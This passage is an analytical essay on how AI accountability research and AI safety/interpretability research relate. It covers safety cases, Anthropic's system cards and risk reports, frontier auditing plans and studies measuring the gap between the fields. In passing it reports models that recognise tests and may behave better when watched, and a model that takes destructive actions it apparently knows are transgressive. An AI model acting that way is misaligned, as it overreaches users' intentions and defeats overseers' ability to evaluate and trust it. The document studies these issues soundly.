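Habli and colleagues can offer less for general-purpose models. They adapt the structure of *Safety Cases*, in which the developer takes each dangerous ability and argues that the model lacks it or that something controls it. As supporting evidence they list evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers attack the model. Interpretability could add evidence about whether a model is hiding its behaviour during tests. Habli and colleagues hold that safety depends on context, but they treat a tendency to hide behaviour as worrying in any setting. They would have developers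 show with high confidence that a model doesn't have this tendency, then judge safety once somebody has chosen a use.

Internals evidence could also support the transparency part of the ethical argument, which requires an explanation to be true, relevant, sufficiently informative and clear to the person who receives it. A list of sparse autoencoder features might be true but unclear to that person. The argument's notation also lets a developer attach a separate argument about confidence to any step. That separate argument would include the probe's error rate on realistic CVs and the remaining doubts.

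The scheme is the clearest attempt so far to address an applicant's complaint and a model's hidden behaviour in the same document. Nobody has shown that it works for a frontier model, and Habli and colleagues call for case studies. It also leaves a good deal of discretion to whoever accepts the trade-offs, who may be "affected stakeholders or their representatives", and a regulator can count as a representative. Feakins, Habli and Morgan observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have become prominent in leading developers' safety policies, so the companies may settle much of the practice first.

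### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic already reports evidence from inside its models in system cards, the documents it publishes with each release. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an alignment assessment, which examines whether the model might deceive, sabotage or cheat. For that assessment, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model contribute to an output.

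A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. To check for this, Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated, then repeated tests for deception, sycophancy and harmful behaviour by agents. If a model behaves much worse after such a change, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring, provided the intervention removed the recognition and did little else. Anthropic had reason to check, since a passage from the card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that further analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.

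Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. Readers of the card can't check this because they don't have the model's weights. They would also need the representation that Anthropic read as awareness, the cases it came from, and how often the same representation appears during harmless work.

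According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, external testing supported the company's conclusion that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers. That testing checked a claim about the pace of AI research, and the interpretability findings would need a separate check. The card's summary attributes its results on bias and users' wellbeing to standard evaluations. Anthropic's internals work has therefore mainly been used to study deception and control, and a rejected job applicant would find little in it to use.

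Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims about misalignment. The third is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Four sub-claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. If the internals evidence in that assessment were wrong, the fourth sub-claim would be weaker, but the other three might still hold. However, all four rest on work by Anthropic, which wants to use the models. In one section Claude reviews the assessment, but it is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer.

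That summer, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. This evidence from outside the models gave Anthropic a reason to trust its overall argument less, but it didn't show which findings about the models' internals, if any, had been mistaken.

METR has reviewed some of this work. thezvi describes METR in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as questioning the risk report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. In another report, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating such research. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic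 couldn't be confident of this given METR's estimate, although the estimate concerned a different internal model. Publication let outsiders see the disagreement, but Anthropic still made the decision.

### Who reads the full report?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), to which more than forty researchers contributed, is the fullest recent plan for changing this. It calls for independent auditors to examine whole companies as well as their models. It warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole, a mistake close to the framing trap described by Selbst and colleagues. Auditors would have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide.

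Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first, which they recommend for frontier AI in general, matches the best current practice, and its auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second involves more private information and a broader look at the company, and they recommend that the leading developers reach it soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. An auditor at the lower levels might therefore train a sound probe on the model's internals and still be unable to rule out that the company had supplied a different model from the one it sells.

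Full reports would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, and the board is a forum in Bovens' sense because it can dismiss an executive. But the board answers to the company's owners, so the public would be represented only when regulators also received the full report. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. That body could punish a careless auditor, but someone else would have to punish a developer that ignored a careful one.

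Payment is another weakness. Casper and colleagues point out that companies tend to prefer lenient auditors, which pushes other auditors to become lenient too, and that a poor audit can do harm by creating unearned trust in the system. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want limits on shopping around for auditors and urgent work on other ways to pay them. Audits can also be too narrow. Casper and colleagues observe that early outside audits of GPT-4 concentrated on dangerous abilities and apparently left out discrimination, and that an audit can miss harms to groups nobody consulted. The risks in the 2026 plan range from cyberattacks to addiction and self-harm, and can include unintended errors that hurt third parties, so a biased hiring decision could count if an auditor chose to look for it.

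Suppose an audit did this and found that a model lowers the scores of people with gaps caused by illness. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, because a change to the model can make the finding outdated within days. If the public summary leaves out the model's version and the dates, the applicant can't tell whether the finding covers her rejection, and her lawyer won't know which pages of the full report to ask for.

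## How separate are the two fields, and why?

Helping a rejected applicant use an audit requires knowing both how the model works internally and how to hold an employer to account. Few papers combine the two kinds of knowledge, though the number depends on what one counts. The available measurements compare AI ethics with AI safety, which are broader fields than accountability research and internals research. Ethics papers, for example, include studies of data labelers' working conditions, and safety papers include work on agents that learn by trial and error.

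### What 3,555 papers discuss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh represented ethics with all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted entirely to safety, so they extended an earlier collection with papers, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. Both collections end in July 2025.

They then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the concerns or methods of both. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes. They couldn't get the full text of 19 papers, so the table covers 3,536.

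| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

A confrontational paper might argue that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. A paper in the coexistence group presents ethical and safety concerns as connected but doesn't address the other field's arguments. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational.

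To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rarer modes, plus 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 74% of papers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.24 ÷ 0.5 = 0.48. The first comparison gave a κ of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own score if the reasons persuaded them. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were, so the earlier ones are a better guide to independent agreement, and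 their low values make the counts for the three small groups uncertain.

The count of disengaged papers, the large group, is more reliable. If 3% of the papers the model called disengaged belonged elsewhere, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Correcting an error of that size would add about 100 papers to the 163 in the rarer modes, but more than 92% of all papers would still be disengaged.

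The meaning of disengagement is less clear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but we can't identify a refusal from the scores. A paper on bias in credit scoring that never mentions AI safety gets the lowest marks even if its authors read safety research every week. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. In any two neighbouring fields, most papers probably don't engage with the other field, so the 95.4% figure would be more informative if we had the same figure for another pair.

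The choice of papers may also distort the result. This scheme counts a paper as ethics based on where it appeared, which would include the FAccT paper on black-box audits by Casper and colleagues, several of whom study model internals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also leave out "sociotechnical AI safety", the most obvious candidate for work between the fields, because they find it unclear what the term means in practice. Their collection consists of formal papers, so it can miss arguments on web forums, where much of the safety community talks.

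### One worry, two sets of tools

Researchers in both fields worry about opacity, but they study it with different tools. Ethics researchers examine automated decisions whose explanations are missing, unsuitable or useless to the people who receive them. Safety researchers want to understand, monitor and control what a model does. Both groups use some older methods, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change. But sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a model work together to produce a behaviour, are still rare in ethics papers. Exceptions include a 2025 AIES paper on what makes a good explanation in mechanistic interpretability.

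Papers that cross between the fields seem to use these methods less often than disengaged papers do. In the three rarer modes, between 36% and 41% of papers deal with a group of risks that includes opaque automated decisions, compared with 27% of disengaged papers. Yet only 3% to 10% of them work on transparency, explainability or interpretability as a remedy, compared with 19% of disengaged papers. The individual differences aren't statistically significant once Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh correct for the number of tests, though the direction is the same in all three modes. The pattern is clearer for robustness, the study of how models handle hostile or unusual inputs. None of the 59 bridging papers work on it, compared with a fifth of disengaged papers.

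Authors who engage with the other field therefore write mostly about values and governance. They may cite a model's opacity as a reason for concern, but they seldom study its internals.

One researcher assigned these topics from titles and abstracts alone, with at most three risks or remedies per paper. A fairness paper that used a probe in one experiment would probably not be counted as internals work. Ethics papers therefore likely contain somewhat more internals work than was counted, although the missed work would have to be a small part of each paper.

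### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is another measure of the gap. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They pooled each author's papers to classify authors in the same way, and kept the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

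Their headline result is that 83.1% of collaborations are between authors from the same field. They also report that safety authors collaborate with one another 73.5% of the time, and ethics authors 68.2% of the time. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. The explanation seems to be that the calculation leaves out every collaboration with a mixed author. For each collaboration across the divide, the safety figure implies 0.735 ÷ 0.265 = 2.77 within safety, and the ethics figure implies 0.682 ÷ 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Then

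(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

which is the published number. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, are mixed. The claim that more than four in five collaborations stay within one field is therefore true only of the other half of the network. A mixed author may not do integrated work, of course, since one abstract that matches both keyword lists is enough to earn the label. Still, a study in which most established authors fall between the two camps is weak evidence that the camps are sealed.

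Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But co-authorship networks usually have a few very prolific members, and most of this dependence would exist even if there were no divide. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Removing the 50 best-connected authors reduces the share to 13.2% with the real labels and 14.1% with the shuffled ones.

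Their best evidence shows a smaller effect. Of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. This shortfall of about a fifth is very unlikely to be chance, so the separation between the researchers is real, but it is much milder than the 95.4% figure suggests. Co-authorship data don't measure whether they read each other's work.

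### Asking the researchers

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. It recruited them mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which invites both communities. Of those surveyed, 32 described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative, meaning philosophical work on values.

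People in all four groups valued interdisciplinary research more than they practised it, and technical researchers worked with other disciplines least often. For serious risks that already exist, both sociotechnical and technical researchers rated methods with human participants more useful than methods without, but the estimated difference was smaller among technical researchers (0.42 points, compared with 0.74). Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area.

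People who attend a joint conference and answer a survey about human research are probably more favorable to such research than their colleagues. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the real differences are larger. The survey also covers only half of the question, which is why technical researchers don't study people. A matching survey of accountability researchers would cover why they don't train probes.

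None of this work was designed to find causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave questions about funding and institutions to sociologists and anthropologists. But the usual explanations make different predictions, and for a few of them, someone has observed the supposed cause in operation.

### Same methods, separate conferences

Differences in venue and vocabulary may keep researchers apart even when they share the same aims and methods. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that this happened within interpretability research, where two such groups ignored each other.

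Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already analysing what neural networks represent by 2016, and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. They trained probes, studied single neurons, and debated whether correlations were enough. Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and used it in 2020 for work at OpenAI on image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish his approach from the saliency maps that then dominated interpretability in computer vision. The approach was new in vision, but when the project, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had been doing similar work for years.

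Many of those who followed came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning, and joined because they believed language models might threaten humanity's survival. Until the middle of 2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, since it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the new community existed. Complaints began once its members started submitting to academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of work on its own topic.

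The word "mechanistic" lost its meaning along the way. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of it:

- a claim about the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output;
- any study of a model's internals;
- anything produced by the community that grew up around Olah's work;
- all interpretability research.

A popular 2022 guide to the field illustrates the confusion. It classed activation patching, which tests causes by replacing some of a model's activations, as mechanistic, but put the paper it credited with the technique outside the field.

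Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote this history, are not neutral, since they count their own earlier papers as NLP work. Some of their evidence is also from social media posts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the other side's reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight than the older methods had. Even so, the episode is the best evidence for any of the explanations for the fields' separation. The two groups used much the same tools on the same kind of model, so neither access nor immature methods can explain why they stayed apart.

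*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain how such a separation lasts. It describes the safety community as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas came from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism and the study of existential risk. Four practices hold it together: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student can join a reading group, get career advice, find a job at an AI company and discuss research online without leaving the community. But Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community, so their paper doesn't show whether ethics researchers are any less tightly knit.

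Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at the usual machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

A shared venue may be necessary to bring the two fields together, but it does not seem to be enough. IASEAI is a small test. One of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed said that bridging at the conference "didn't quite work this year", and another thought that it still reflected safety more than ethics because "the safety groups have money and presence". Roytburg and Miller note that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put the topics in separate tracks.

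### Money and careers

If funding and careers shape the divide between the two fields, we would expect researchers to move between them as funding shifts, and those with the least job security to be the most constrained. Direct testimony supports both predictions.

NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic as interest in the field grew, though *Unboxing the Black Box* holds that academia has not broadly adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this shift partly to students needing advisers and funders needing people to fund, and they note that charities linked to effective altruism had given millions in grants. The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which is mainly funded by Coefficient. *The case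 for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient's staff, lists some of what Coefficient funds: the training programme MATS, the career advice service 80,000 Hours, university groups and workshops. Coefficient therefore supports much of the route into the field as well as the research.

Money is only part of the explanation, even here. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave large sums to the same causes and then went bankrupt. The community survived the collapse, as Ahmed and colleagues observe, although it still had other donors.

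Junior researchers described their constraints to Bo and colleagues. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared about benchmarks and artificial general intelligence, planned to slip in the questions they thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with human participants because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Cost is also a constraint. One interviewee put the price of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to drop a study that would have cost $300,000.

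The survey numbers complicate the picture. Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected their research with people, from 0 to 4:

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Effect on career | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.3 |

Lack of funding was about equally a problem for technical and sociotechnical researchers, so it can't explain why the technical group does less of this work. Uncertainty about methods can explain it, since a person who has never designed an interview study won't start one just because a grant is available. Lawyers and sociologists probably have a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, but nobody in the survey answered that question.

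It is well documented that money and supervisors affect what individual researchers study and what they call it, but this does not establish that they keep ethics and safety apart. A funder could test that claim by offering grants that require expertise in both and comparing the winners' later papers with those of applicants who narrowly missed out.

### Explanations that fit but remain untested

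The immaturity of internals methods may explain why ethics researchers don't use circuit analysis, but the wider divide needs another cause. If the methods' immaturity were putting them off, ethics researchers would use the more settled techniques and skip the newer ones, which is roughly what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find. Some safety researchers also doubt that the methods are reliable, and Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from part of its mechanistic interpretability work. But probes and tests for bias in single neurons are years old and fairly simple, so immaturity doesn't explain why ethics researchers would leave them alone. It also doesn't explain why bridging papers avoid robustness, which is an established subject.

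If restricted access explains the separation, people should study internals where weights are public and stick to outputs where they aren't. Academic interpretability research relies heavily on public weights, and Karvonen and Marks edited only open-weight models in their experiments on hiring bias. Since anyone can download those models, restricted access can't stop an ethics researcher from learning the methods. It may still matter more to accountability researchers than to others, because finding out why a particular vendor's product rejected a particular group requires that product, while any available model will do for studying how language models represent gender in general. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers think they must join a company to work on the best models, and that the work feels less relevant without access. Access also varies within companies, according to Transformer,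 and some employees report having little more than academics do.

The most persuasive untested explanation, judging by the pattern of topics, is that the fields study different things. Internals researchers study models, while accountability researchers study decisions, institutions or groups of people. If this divides them, they should share worries but ask different questions, and they should meet where they study the same object. Both predictions hold. On data, ethics researchers ask where it came from and whether anyone consented, while safety researchers ask what the model memorised. On governance, ethics researchers ask who is liable, while safety researchers ask whether the system is reliable. The fields meet on the question of which values a model should follow, where both study what goes into the same training process. Moral reasoning is a subject of about 30% of the bridging and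 confrontational papers but only 10% of disengaged ones. This evidence is a correlation, and it also fits some of the other explanations. The fields might meet on values simply because researchers can write about them without learning the other side's technical methods.

Conflicting values would produce open disagreement, and there is some. Roytburg and Miller describe ethics researchers' complaint that attention to remote catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is harming now, and a complaint from an engineering perspective that calls for justice can be too vague to implement. Krueger says that until recently most academics considered alignment research "very fringe", and Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to convert them.

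Yet the two fields seldom disagree in print, and only 32 papers are confrontational. A second language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded how authors treat each risk or remedy in the 163 papers that engage with or combine the two fields. They endorse it 71% of the time, accept it with conditions 26% of the time, and reject it 1.4% of the time, though nobody checked these judgements against a human reader's. In a survey by Bo and colleagues, researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious four risks were, from the erosion of skills to human extinction.

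However, published papers could show little conflict even if conflict were the main cause of the separation, because researchers who think the other field is misguided can ignore it in less time than it takes to write an angry paper. To distinguish indifference from contempt, someone would have to interview people who never go to joint conferences.

### The case for staying apart

The separation may be a sensible division of labour rather than a problem. If ten researchers each spend one day in five keeping up with another field, their group loses two people's work, so the shared projects have to be worth more than that. Close-knit groups also work quickly. An independent researcher hiring for a new team told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even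 the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier of AI.

The argument from diversity is stronger. Suppose each of two groups has a 30% chance of overlooking some danger. If they work independently, the chance that both overlook it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they train together and come to share assumptions, that chance could be close to 30%. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that a forced synthesis might dilute lines of research that are better pursued separately. They also think confrontation can be useful because it can reveal whose evidence counts and who decides what "real" safety work is.

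But independence is useful only if somebody compares the results. If one group spots a danger, a developer who reads only the other group's work won't benefit. Insularity can also make a group worse at its own subject. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with research on ape language fifty years ago, when committed investigators saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. The critics take scheming seriously, and they want stricter standards from people who already expect to find it. A researcher from another field who had read the papers would be well placed to ask for those standards.

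Another objection is that integration often changes only the terminology. Coexistence is the most common of the three rarer modes, and safety papers are twice as likely as ethics papers to fall into it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that authors may be responding to recent calls for sociotechnical safety by mentioning ethical concerns without engaging with the other field's arguments. Similarly, NLP researchers adopted the word "mechanistic", but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that sharing the term had not fully united the communities using it.

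Bo and colleagues call a related danger "human-washing," in which researchers add a few human participants to make a study look valid without designing it well enough to answer the question. If a conference required every interpretability paper to include a user study, it would get many user studies but perhaps few good ones. Roytburg and Miller's proposal that joint conference tracks should require technical and social scientists to write papers together has a similar weakness, because researchers could comply by adding a co-author in name only.

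### Joining problems instead of communities

"Bridging" can mean bringing communities together, reconciling their moral and political outlooks, or working on problems they already share. In their reply, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend only the last and leave open whether the others are possible or even desirable. Two researchers can work on the same problem even if one thinks extinction is the main risk and the other thinks talk of extinction is a distraction.

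They identify five such problems from the papers that already engage:

- what an evaluation can and can't prove;
- how safeguards interfere with one another;
- how open powerful models should be;
- what happens when many AI systems interact;
- how public oversight can work when developers are racing.

Evaluation is the problem closest to model internals. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect truth may be detecting something else, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. Both groups are asking whether a measurement is valid, and a standard for judging the validity of benchmarks could be extended to probes. About three-quarters of both the ethics papers and the safety papers in the three rarer modes touch on evaluation, but most don't give a joint account of it.

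Studying how safeguards interfere with each other needs both kinds of knowledge more urgently. For example, methods for reducing toxic speech can make a model treat marginalised groups worse. An internals researcher might find that a toxicity filter and the model's handling of a dialect depend on the same features, but someone who knows the dialect's speakers would have to say what they lose when the filter is on. Roytburg and Miller similarly propose a benchmark on which a model must both resist attacks and treat groups fairly. They also recommend mechanistic interpretability for the deep audits that ethics researchers have called for.

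This reply answers the worry about diversity quite well, since neither field has to give up its own agenda. It is less successful at keeping worldviews out, because people first have to agree on what the shared problem is. Bridging and confrontational papers are about equally common on the question of which values a model should follow. Bridging authors use a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to work on an ethical question. Their critics deny that contested values can be combined into a single target, so they think the joint project starts from a mistake. How a model treats gaps in a CV may be easier to work on together, because people who disagree about much else can agree on which CVs have gaps and what would count as a penalty.

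There is also no evidence yet that bridging the two fields produces better research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 59 papers that do this, 38 from safety and 21 from ethics, and recorded their topics. They didn't examine whether those papers found anything that the two fields would have missed working separately.
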